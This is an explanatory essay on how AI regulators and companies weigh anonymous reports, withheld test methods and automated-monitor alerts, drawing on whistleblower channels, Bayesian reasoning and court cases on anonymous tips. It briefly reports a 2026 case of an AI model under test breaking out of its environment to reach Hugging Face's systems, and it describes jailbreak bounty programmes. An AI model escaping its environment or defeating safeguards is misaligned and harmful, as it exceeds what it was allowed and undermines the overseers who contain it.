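# Contesting AI governance decisions that rest on anonymous or undisclosed evidence

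## The kinds of unattributed evidence and the channels it arrives by

Unattributed evidence is evidence whose source or method is hidden from the party it counts against. In AI governance, it may be an employee's unsigned report to a regulator, or an alert from monitoring software whose operator will not explain how the software works. Regulators and AI companies act on such evidence by opening investigations, suspending or retraining models, fining developers or dismissing engineers. Anyone who contests such a decision has to answer an accusation without seeing everything behind it.

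Courts have long had to decide what the police may do on an anonymous tip and how far a government may rely on secret intelligence, and most of the procedures an AI regulator could borrow come from those cases. The channels for reporting on AI are newer. Since late 2025, the European Union has opened an anonymous inbox for people who work in AI, and California has begun to require an anonymous channel inside the largest AI companies. A bill pending in the U.S. Congress would protect AI workers who report under their own names. A channel's design affects every later stage of a dispute because it determines whether an official can ask the source follow-up questions.

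### Who knows the source, and who sees the content

The decision-maker is the regulator, auditor or AI company that takes the measure. The affected party is anyone the measure burdens, such as the model's developer, a business that has built a product on the model, its users, or an employee accused in a report. A monitor is a person, organisation or automated system that watches a model's behaviour and reports on it.

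| Case | Who knows the source | Who can see the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous source | Only the source | The decision-maker sees the whole report; the affected party sees what the decision-maker passes on | An engineer writes to a regulator and gives no name |
| Confidential source | The source and the decision-maker | The decision-maker sees the whole report; the affected party sees what the decision-maker passes on | A former employee gives an investigator a signed statement on condition that the company does not learn her name |
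| Named source with withheld tests or data | Everyone | The source, and sometimes the decision-maker; the affected party sees the conclusions | A testing firm reports that a model helps with malware and keeps its prompts back |
| Automated monitor with withheld design or logs | Usually everyone knows who operates it | The operator; others see an alert or a summary | A company closes a customer's account because a classifier flagged its traffic |

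Newspapers call both anonymous and confidential sources "anonymous". The difference matters little to the developer, which faces a claim without a name either way, but it matters a lot to the decision-maker. An official who knows that a report comes from a member of the developer's evaluation team can confirm her employment, ask whether she has a grudge, and compare her account with a colleague's. If the report is an unsigned letter, the official has only the text and any leads it provides.

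A testing firm may put its name to a finding but withhold its method. The developer then knows who ran the test, but not which version of the model the firm tested, how many attempts it made or how it scored the answers. Without these details, the same conclusion could describe a model that gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts or one that gives it every second time. The firm may have a legitimate reason for withholding the method. If the finding rests on a working jailbreak (a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block), publishing the prompts would let others use it.

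When the evidence comes from an automated monitor, the affected party cannot challenge the source's motives or reputation. The monitor can still be wrong, for example because its operator set the threshold too low or because it misclassifies security research as an attack. To show this, the affected party would need the logs and some measure of how often the monitor errs. In these disputes, the AI company is often the one holding the undisclosed evidence rather than the one contesting it, since it runs the monitor and the affected party is a customer or employee.

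These cases can also occur together. Suppose an employee anonymously sends a regulator alerts from an in-house monitor, without the logs behind them. The regulator then doesn't know who sent the alerts or how the monitor produced them, and identifying the sender would not show that the monitor works.

### The decisions at stake and the means of answering them

The mildest action a decision-maker can take on unattributed evidence is to open an investigation. In the EU, the AI Office decides whether to do so. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. In New York, the decision belongs to the attorney general, Letitia James, who has invited AI workers to send her confidential complaints through a secure portal. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About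 NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, she can already act on these complaints under a state data-security law, and from 1 January 2027 she will also be able to use the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety disclosure and incident reporting by large AI developers. An investigation requires the developer to produce documents and use lawyers and staff time, but the model stays in use while it runs.

A restriction does more damage and does it sooner. Authorities and companies can impose one as an interim measure, before any final decision on the facts. The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is a recent example. Businesses that build on a suspended model lose it on the same day as everyone else, although the report behind the suspension may have had nothing to do with them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the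 commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also have a new under secretary license independent organisations to assess developers. Those assessors would be named sources, and it would quickly matter how much of their test material a developer could see.

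Retraining is mostly the developer's decision, and some of the burden falls on users who relied on the model's earlier behavior. Public authorities impose fines. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million; legislators cut it from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A company can also act against a person. An anonymous report accusing a manager may end that manager's career, and an individual has far less money than a developer to fight back.

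Lawyers use four terms for the ways to contest a decision. Notice means telling the affected party the allegation and the measure the decision-maker proposes or has taken. A gist is a summary of withheld evidence, detailed enough for the affected party to answer it. "A credible source reports unsafe behaviour" would be too vague, but "in May a tester obtained working attack code from this version of the model" might be enough, since the developer can search its records for May. Access to the file is the right to see the documents the authority holds on the case, including any that help the developer. In cross-examination, the opposing side questions a witness, usually through a lawyer and in front of the person who will decide, to expose a mistake, a bias or a lie.

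An authority can fairly easily give notice of an unsigned report and a gist of its contents, but it cannot offer the author for cross-examination in the usual form because it does not know where to find her. When the evidence comes from an automated monitor, the only people to question are those who built or run it.

### Why reporters withhold their names

The most obvious reason people give evidence anonymously is fear of losing their jobs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link with her objections. She flatly denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower protection,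 say that almost nobody could prove whether the dismissal was retaliation. The case does not prove that it was, and they do not claim otherwise. A colleague who watched the episode may well decide to withhold her own name.

Confidentiality agreements add a second risk, because signing a report also gives evidence that the signatory broke a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for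 AI Whistleblower Protection Act* also describes a "chilling effect" from the severance and non-disclosure terms that AI companies allegedly use.

The law also protects safety warnings less well than reports of fraud. According to Sayidali and colleagues, US law generally protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. They give the example of an employee who foresees that a model under test could break out of its environment and reach another company's systems, as an OpenAI model did with the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. It is unclear whether any statute would have protected her if she had told a government body beforehand.

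Leaving out the author's name may also not be enough to hide who wrote a report, because work on the most advanced models happens in small teams and a useful report contains details. At a developer with 2,000 staff, for example, a report that describes a particular safety evaluation narrows the field to perhaps forty people who had access to the results. If it mentions a meeting at which someone overruled the evaluators, the field narrows to eight, and the author may be the only one of them who objected at the time. These numbers are invented, but this kind of narrowing is typical. If the author blurs the date and leaves out the meeting, the developer can no longer tell which event it has to answer for. A gist has the same problem, since the sentence that would let the developer reply is often the one that identifies the author.

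### The European Union's inbox and its two complaint forms

The AI Office opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders at AI companies, called it the first channel of its kind in the world. AIWI had given limited advice on the tool's policies, so it was praising a project it had contributed to. It also quoted two unnamed insiders from its own survey, who both wanted a dedicated place to take concerns.

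The European Commission limits its AI Act whistleblower tool to people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, and AIWI adds suppliers. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but the EU's rules against retaliation would not protect an engineer in California, for example. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, the general law on protecting people who report breaches, reporters qualify for protection without proof if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information at the time.

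The inbox matters most for later disputes because it lets officials question an anonymous reporter, which they cannot do with an unsigned letter. The reporter submits her account in any official EU language, with documents if she has them, and need not give a name. An official can then put a question in the inbox tied to that report, and she can return to answer it, still without giving a name. The official can ask which version of the model she means, how she learned of the problem, and whether some record would confirm it. If the developer's explanation later contradicts her account, the official can ask her about the contradiction.

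This channel still has limits. The official cannot confirm that the author holds the job she claims unless she sends proof, which may identify her. Nobody can make her keep checking the inbox, and if she stops, the AI Office has only what she already sent.

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within fourteen working days whether the matter falls within its powers. It then gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines all benefit the reporter. They do not set when the developer hears of the allegation, so a developer could be under examination for months before receiving any notice.

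The AI Office has promised reporters a good deal of secrecy. AIWI notes that three designated staff members receive the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Separate EU rules govern when an accused company may learn a reporter's identity. AIWI adds that it cannot verify how well any of this works in practice. For the first eight months, reporters had little protection besides secrecy. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people who broke non-disclosure agreements by reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection applies from 2 August 2026. AIWI had argued that it applied earlier because the AI Act is a product-safety law and the Directive already covered those, but a cautious employee would have been unlikely to risk her job on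 that argument.

The AI Office also takes complaints, but not anonymously. One form, under Article 85 of the AI Act, is open to any individual or organisation that believes a provider or deployer of an AI system within the Office's exclusive competence has broken the Act. The complainant has to state the country of the incident and describe the alleged breach in detail. The European Commission says the form is "not an anonymous reporting channel" and asks for identification and contact details so that it can assess the complaint.

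The other form, under Article 89(2), is for downstream providers, companies whose own AI system contains someone else's general-purpose model. They can use it to allege that the model's maker has breached Articles 53 to 55. These articles cover technical documentation and copyright policy, among other things, and require the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons and sign.

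A complainant who uses either form is a confidential source, because the AI Office knows who is complaining and undertakes to handle the complaint confidentially. Its officials can telephone the complainant, ask for contracts and test results, and assess the motive, which is worth doing when a downstream provider may be in a price dispute with the company it accuses. With the complainant's consent, they can also pass an Article 85 complaint to a national authority. Confidentiality gives little protection to a small firm that has already raised the same fault with the developer's support desk, because the developer will guess who complained.

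An independent researcher may be unable to use any of these channels. The whistleblower tool is closed to her if she has no working relationship with the developer. The Article 85 form does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, and the Article 89(2) form is only for companies that have built on the model.

### California's channel inside the company

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires "large frontier developers" to have an internal process through which a "covered employee" can report anonymously. The Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems* describes large frontier developers as companies with more than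 $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Legislature's summary, the employee must believe in good faith that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and consider it too high.

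The law covers few employees. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes them as those responsible for assessing or managing AI risks. The California Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The narrowing also makes it harder to stay anonymous. If only the risk team has a right to use the channel, an unsigned message sent through it probably comes from that team, which may have a dozen members.

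The company accused in a report is often the one that receives it. This has one advantage for finding out the truth, because the company's investigators can open the logs, rerun the evaluation and interview the engineers without asking anyone's permission. How much they can ask the author depends on the reporting system the company has built. SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who reported, which implies some way of reaching an anonymous author, but it leaves the design to the developer. The investigators are also better placed than any regulator to identify the author, because they can see who opened which document.

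The internal process does not by itself send the report to a public authority, so an employee who wants the state to act has to report separately to a regulator. The Act protects employees who do this. A regulator that instead learns of the matter from the company will have the company's account of an anonymous message and no way of its own to question the author.

### The federal bill and reporting under one's own name

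The main proposal in Congress aims to make it less risky for whistleblowers to give their names. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress regards as compulsory. In late September, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley also tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that a single objection defeats. The article, dated 5 November, describes the whistleblower bill as still pending. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security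 Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain after the midterm elections.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect workers from retaliation for reporting but would not create an anonymous channel. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten or blacklist a worker for telling a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a superior about a breach of federal law or a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The bill would also protect reports that the company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Workers would need only to reasonably believe what they report. Former employees and independent contractors would also be covered. Sayidali and colleagues credit the defence-bill version with adding contractors, but the 2025 text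 already includes them. No contract could waive these rights, including through a clause that requires the worker to go to arbitration first.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if 180 days passed without a final decision. If she won, she would get her job back with double back pay and compensation. The bill takes its burdens of proof from the whistleblower law for airline employees. The worker has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule would matter more than the size of the award to someone like the OpenAI executive, whose dismissal already has a competing explanation.

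Anyone who seeks the remedy gives up secrecy, however, because the Department of Labor must notify everyone the complaint names, including the employer. If the bill passed, it would probably lead some anonymous sources to become confidential or named ones, whom officials could interview at length. It would do less for people who fear losing a career in a small industry, because reinstatement comes after the dismissal and cannot make other companies want to hire them.

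### Programmes for reporting jailbreaks

Outside researchers who break a model's safeguards mostly report to the developer, through programmes that grew out of the software industry's "bug bounties", which are payments for reporting security flaws. In May 2025 Anthropic used the bounty platform HackerOne to offer up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. In July OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose universal jailbreak got its ChatGPT agent through a ten-part test on biological and chemical hazards. OpenAI required applicants to give their names and affiliations, and those it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings.

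In these programmes the developer knows the researcher and can question them. It hardly needs to, because it can test the prompt on its own model without relying on the researcher's honesty. Others see much less. When a developer tightens its filters in response, a business whose product stops working can tell that something has changed but not whether the jailbreak justified it. A regulator who hears of the finding from a researcher under such an agreement may get the conclusion without the prompts. In that case the researcher is a named source with a withheld method.

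Some researchers stay outside the programmes because they want to publish, or because their testing broke the developer's terms of use and they would rather not say so under their own names. The developer can still test a jailbreak posted under a pseudonym if the post includes the prompt. If the post has only a screenshot without the prompt, the developer has to message the account to ask for it and may get no reply.

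## How much weight unattributed evidence can bear

A developer can test a jailbreak prompt without trusting whoever sent it, but a regulator usually can't test the claims in an unsigned letter this way and must decide how much to believe its writer.

### What a hidden source takes away

An official who knows an author's motive can judge how hard to check the claim, though a competitor or an employee who has just missed a promotion may still be telling the truth. The author's access also matters. An evaluator who ran a test and a salesperson who heard about it could both write that the model "failed its malware evaluation", but only the evaluator would know what counted as a failure. A known author may have a track record, such as five earlier reports that proved accurate, while a pseudonym registered last week has none. The official also can't easily tell whether two unsigned reports came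 from different people.

Detail partly makes up for not knowing who the source is. If an anonymous letter gives the internal name of an evaluation and the hour it ran, the writer was probably close to the work, but may still be mistaken or lying.

Who reported a claim, and why, matters little if somebody else can reproduce it. If the claim is that a certain prompt gets a certain version of a model to write working attack code, a tester can try the prompt whatever the reporter's motives. The tester does need the details of the original test, including the model version. But Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version that caused the trouble.

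A tester who has only a description of the system will also miss some faults. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a program that calculates the strength of DNA evidence. Auditors who examined its source code found that it left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA, a choice that was missing from its documentation and that overstated the likelihood of guilt. They had access to the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure in another case.

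If an unsigned letter alleges that a manager overruled the safety team in March, the official needs minutes, messages or a witness to confirm it, because no test of the model can show what people did.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to put numbers on this. In its simplest form it uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

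The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it was equally likely to turn up either way.

In an invented case, a regulator receives an anonymous report that a model's safeguards fail when a user splits a dangerous request across several messages. Past testing suggests that 5% of comparable models have this defect, or odds of 1 to 19. The regulator thinks such a report is ten times as likely if the defect is real as if it isn't, which raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. An independent laboratory then tests the model and finds the defect, a result that is 16 times as likely if the defect is real. The odds rise to 160 to 19, or about 89%.

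Suppose 100 of 2,000 comparable models have the defect and the other 1,900 are sound. If someone sends an anonymous report about 30% of the defective models and 3% of the sound ones, there will be 30 true reports and 57 false ones, so 34% of the reports will be true. The false reports outnumber the true ones because sound models far outnumber defective ones. An accurate automated monitor can produce mostly false alarms for the same reason. The laboratory's test finds the defect in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly finds it in 5% of those that don't. It therefore confirms 24 of the 30 true reports and about 3 of the 57 false ones, so about 89% of the confirmed reports are true.

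About 60 of the 87 reports would fail the test, and 6 of those would be true. A failed test would therefore lower the probability that a report is true from 34% to 10%, which is still twice the initial 5%.

The ratio of ten reflects the regulator's uncertainty about who wrote the report. Suppose each model has one potential reporter, who is equally likely to be an evaluator with access to the test results or a person with a grudge. The evaluator writes in 55% of cases when the defect is real and, by mistake, in 1% when it isn't. The person with the grudge writes 5% of the time regardless. Averaging the two gives the 30% and 3% used above, and so a ratio of ten and a probability of 34%. If the regulator learned that the evaluator had written the report, the ratio would be 55 and the probability 74%. If it learned that the person with the grudge had written it, the report wouldn't be evidence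 either way, and the probability would go back to 5%.

In a real case nobody has figures this good, and the answer depends heavily on the prior probability. With a prior of 1%, the same report raises the probability to 9%, and the same laboratory result then raises it to 62%. With a prior of 20%, the two figures are 71% and 98%. If a regulator wrote down its prior and its reasons for choosing it, the developer could at least contest them.

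### Reports that share an origin

If a second anonymous report of the same defect arrives and the regulator multiplies the odds by ten again, they become 100 to 19 and the probability rises to 84%, almost as high as after the laboratory test. This is correct only if the second author found the defect independently. If the same engineer wrote both letters, or the second author is repeating what the first told her, the second letter would have arrived whether or not the defect was real, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 34%.

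To find the ratio for the second report, the regulator should take the first report as given and compare how likely the second was if the defect is real with how likely it was if the defect is not. An intermediate case is one in which the second report's authors read the first and then made a brief check of their own. If that check is worth a ratio of 2, the probability that the defect is real rises to 51%.

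An employee can easily, and unintentionally, make her own account look like several independent ones. She reports through the company's internal channel, hears nothing, writes to the EU AI Office and then talks to a journalist. The Office now has her report, a news story and perhaps an inquiry from a member of parliament who read the story, all based on her account. Shared mistakes are the best clue to this kind of duplication. If two letters give the same wrong date for a meeting, they probably have a common source. An official using a two-way anonymous inbox can also ask the author how she knows.

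Named sources can overlap too. Cen and colleagues describe two court fights over defendants' access to the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court refused access in 2015, relying partly on peer-reviewed studies of the program's accuracy. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court examined who had written the studies. The program's developer, who had a financial interest in it, was an author of six of the seven, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. The studies therefore provided little independent confirmation of the program's accuracy, and the court granted access.

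A replication needs the same scrutiny. A laboratory that reuses the original reporter's scoring script will repeat any error in it, so its result will warrant a ratio much lower than 16.

### How sure a decision-maker has to be

Whether 34% is enough depends on what the regulator means to do. Let p be the probability that the defect is real. Let C be the cost of acting if it turns out not to be, and L the loss from failing to act if it turns out to be real, after subtracting what the measure itself would have cost. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and holding back carries an expected loss of p × L. Acting is the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C. Rearranged, that means acting when p is above

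p* = C / (C + L)

The table applies this to three measures, with invented figures in millions of euros.

| Measure | C, cost of acting wrongly | L, loss from wrongly not acting | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Restricting the model for two weeks | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Imposing a fine | 45 | 5 | 90% |

An inquiry takes staff time and lawyers' fees, so a small chance of a serious defect justifies it. A restriction hurts the developer and every business that depends on the model. A mistaken fine costs money and damages reputation. Delaying a justified fine does little harm, because the regulator can impose it later on better evidence and the fine does not itself make the model safer. On these figures, the anonymous report alone would justify an inquiry and a short restriction. Even after the laboratory's result, the probability would be 89%, just short of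 what a fine requires.

A longer restriction can require stronger evidence. If the restriction runs for six weeks and C triples to 60 while L stays the same, the threshold rises to 50%, and the report alone no longer justifies the restriction. The regulator can also wait for a test before deciding. If a laboratory can run the test by tomorrow evening, waiting risks only the harm that might occur in a day, which for most defects is small.

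The formula has two weaknesses. It adds up losses that fall on different people, so a start-up's bankruptcy is weighed against the safety of strangers. And L is often a guess. If an anonymous author alleges a catastrophe and the regulator enters a loss of €100 billion, the threshold for a two-week restriction drops to 0.02%, and almost any letter would be enough to restrict almost any model. But alleging a greater harm doesn't make a report more likely to be true. Catastrophic defects are rarer than ordinary ones, so a regulator that raises L because of an allegation should also lower the prior probability. Otherwise, an unknown author can lower the threshold simply by alleging a greater harm.

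### Anonymous tips to the police

Most American case law on how much corroboration an anonymous accusation needs comes from cases about police stops. Under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, an officer may briefly stop someone on "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted an anonymous tip in *Alabama v. White* (1990). The caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a particular apartment at a particular time, in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight, and drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers went to the building and saw the car. A woman came out empty-handed and drove four miles by the most direct route towards the motel. The police stopped her just short of it, and she agreed to a search. They found marijuana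 in an attaché case in the car and later three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

The Court agreed that the call by itself gave almost no reason to think the caller honest or well informed, but relied on officers seeing White do what the caller had predicted. Anyone could have described a parked car, but few people know where someone is about to go, and the majority thought that a person who knew White's plans probably also knew about her crimes. The Court added that the police needed less corroboration than in *Illinois v. Gates*, an earlier tip case, because they needed less suspicion. It still called this a "close case".

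Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that neighbours often know when someone leaves for work and where she is going, but not what is in her briefcase. White, he suggested, might have been a clerk on the motel's evening shift. Anyone who knew her well enough to bear a grudge could have made the same prediction, and the caller could even have been another police officer with a hunch. Smith and Jacobs (1996), in *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny*, also questioned whether such a tip should be enough for a stop.

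Ten years later, in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Court unanimously rejected an anonymous tip as grounds for a search. A caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young men there, searched the one in a plaid shirt and took a gun from his pocket. The Court considered only what the officers knew before the search. The caller had given them no predictions to check and hadn't explained how he knew about the gun. Florida argued that the description had proved accurate. The Court replied that an accurate description helps police find the person the caller means but doesn't show that he has a gun, and that a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality".

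This distinction applies well to AI. Suppose an unsigned letter alleges that a developer switched off a safeguard for its largest customers, and it correctly names the model, the product team and the release date. All three details were in the press release, so they help the regulator find the right model but give no reason to believe the allegation. If the letter had also correctly predicted that the developer would remove a certain log from its customers' dashboard the following Tuesday, the regulator would have reason to think the writer had inside knowledge. Stevens's objection would still apply, because hundreds of employees may know the release schedule and only a few of them know about the safeguard.

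Florida also argued that guns are dangerous enough to justify a lower standard. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make an exception for firearms, but it left open whether a danger as grave as a bomb might excuse a lack of reliability. The Court has not resolved how to treat such cases, where the potential loss (L) is very large.

The Court gave an anonymous tip more weight in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014), by five votes to four. A 911 caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off the road, and gave its licence plate. Police found the truck about 18 minutes after the call and 19 miles further south, followed it for five minutes, stopped it and discovered 30 pounds of marijuana. Justice Thomas, for the majority, found reason to believe the caller because she was describing her own experience, had called too soon afterwards to have much time to invent a story, and had used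 an emergency system that can trace callers, which makes lying risky.

Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought that the caller's claim to be an eyewitness did nothing to show that she was one. The police had confirmed only where the truck was. He also thought that what they saw counted against the tip, since a drunk driver ought to have swerved at some point in the five minutes they followed the truck. The majority answered that drivers take more care when they see a police car. SCOTUSblog described the ruling as a significant addition to police powers, and Grossman (2016) argued that the Court had misapplied its own earlier decisions. The caller had apparently given her name, but prosecutors did not introduce the recording of her call as evidence, so the courts treated her as anonymous.

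The argument over the five quiet minutes will come up whenever a test of a model finds nothing. A regulator may conclude that the report was wrong, or suspect that the developer fixed the fault after hearing about the inquiry. Without a stored copy of the earlier version, the regulator can't tell which. The point about traceable callers counts against most AI reporting channels, because they are designed to keep their users unidentifiable, and those users have no reason to fear being caught in a lie.

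All of these cases concern stops lasting a few minutes. For AI, the nearest equivalent is opening an inquiry. A regulator could not use the cases to justify acting on a corroborated tip to fine a developer or keep its model off the market for months.

### Hearsay before agencies

A court reviewing an American agency's final decision usually asks whether "substantial evidence" supports it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Agencies may consider hearsay, which is a statement by someone who does not testify. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971).

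Pedro Perales, a truck driver from San Antonio, claimed disability benefits for a back injury. His own doctor testified in person that he was totally and permanently disabled. Five other doctors had found little wrong and in some cases suspected exaggeration, but their evidence came only in written reports, and none of them attended the hearing. The Court held, six to three, that their reports could count as substantial evidence, even against live testimony.

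The Court listed nine reasons, and most of them depend on knowing who the doctors were. They were independent practitioners with no stake in the result. They had examined Perales themselves, using accepted tests, and had recorded what they did. They came from different specialties, worked separately and did not contradict one another. Perales could have requested a subpoena requiring any of them to appear and answer questions, but he hadn't. The Court also mentioned the burden of bringing doctors to more than 20,000 hearings a year, though it said this did not control the outcome. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought cross-examining the doctors was essential.

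Later courts held agencies to these conditions. In *Browne v. Richardson*, as summarised by Mass Legal Services, a doctor reviewed the papers but neither examined the claimant nor testified. The court held that his report was "hearsay based on hearsay" and could not by itself be substantial evidence. In *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare* (1979), a federal appeals court ruled against an agency that had relied heavily on a doctor's report without giving the claimant any chance to rebut it.

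An unsigned letter about an AI model meets almost none of the *Perales* conditions. The agency can't show that the author is impartial or that she examined anything, and nobody can subpoena her. A report from a named testing firm that withholds its prompts meets more of them, since the developer knows who ran the test and can ask for the testers to appear. But the Court could rely on medical examinations following a routine that any other doctor would recognise. AI testers have no comparable routine, so readers must take much more on trust when a report omits its method. A consultant who has only read the firm's summary is in the same position as the doctor in *Browne*.

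The setting of *Perales* also makes it weak support for penalizing a developer based on an unknown employee's disputed accusation. The Court described the benefits agency as a neutral judge of claims and stressed that nobody was accusing the doctors of lying. A regulator seeking to fine a developer is much closer to an opponent, and a developer accused by an unknown employee will often say that the employee made it up.

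### A document of unknown origin in a European cartel

In the closest European case, the European Commission in 1999 fined eight makers of seamless steel tubes, four European and four Japanese, a total of €99 million for agreeing to stay out of each other's home markets. Its evidence included a paper, which the courts called the "sharing key" document, setting out how the companies would divide sales in other markets. An informant had given it to the Commission in November 1997. He said he had got it from a sales agent of one of the companies, but did not name the agent. The Commission had therefore met the informant but did not know the agent's identity, and the accused companies did not know either person's.

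Mannesmann, the German producer, argued that an anonymous document should be excluded because the company could not check whether it was genuine, and an unknown person might have forged it to hurt a competitor. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Salzgitter Mannesmann GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007). It held that an anonymous origin does not make a document inadmissible, because EU courts are free to weigh any evidence according to its reliability and the Commission may need to protect its informants.

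The judges agreed with the lower court that the document's credibility was "necessarily reduced", because nobody knew how it came to be written and nobody could verify the Commission's account. They also accepted that anonymous evidence cannot establish a breach of competition law by itself. This document had value only because specific details in it matched other evidence, above all the statements of Mr Verluca, the head of the oil and gas business at Vallourec, another of the companies. He had spoken to inspectors about fourteen months before the document arrived. Mannesmann had also been able to comment on the document and its origin.

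Verluca was not a disinterested witness, since the Commission cut Vallourec's fine by 40% for co-operating. But the other companies knew who he was, what he was in a position to know and what his company had gained, so they could challenge his account openly. The anonymous paper added detail to a case that already rested on testimony they could contest.

Another producer, Dalmine, had brought its own challenge before the Court of First Instance in *Dalmine v Commission* (2004), and its appeal failed on the same day as Mannesmann's. The Court's press release, *The Court Upholds the Judgment of the Court of First Instance* (2007), gives the remaining fines as €10.08 million for Dalmine and €12.6 million for Mannesmann. The lower court had already reduced Mannesmann's fine because the Commission had not proved the cartel's full duration.

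This is probably the best available guide to what would happen if the AI Office relied on an anonymous document. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the same courts would hear an appeal. An AI case would also depend mainly on documents, many containing business secrets. The Court gave this as one of its reasons for treating cartel cases differently from criminal trials, where human-rights law limits convictions based on anonymous witnesses. But the judges tied their reasoning to the conditions of competition investigations, and they have not yet decided whether it applies to the AI Act.

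### How organisations treat anonymous reports

Data from company hotlines are the closest thing to a record of how often anonymous allegations turn out to be true. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, has for years published figures in which companies substantiate a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, but still substantiate many anonymous reports.

That gap can appear even if anonymous reporters are as truthful as named ones. Suppose 60% of both kinds of report are true. Investigators confirm 80% of the true named reports but only 55% of the true anonymous ones, because they can't call the reporter when they get stuck. They will then record 48% of named reports and 33% of anonymous ones as substantiated. An "unsubstantiated" report may be false, or the investigator may have run out of leads. Most hotline reports also concern workplace conduct such as harassment, so their substantiation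 rates are a poor guide to claims about AI models.

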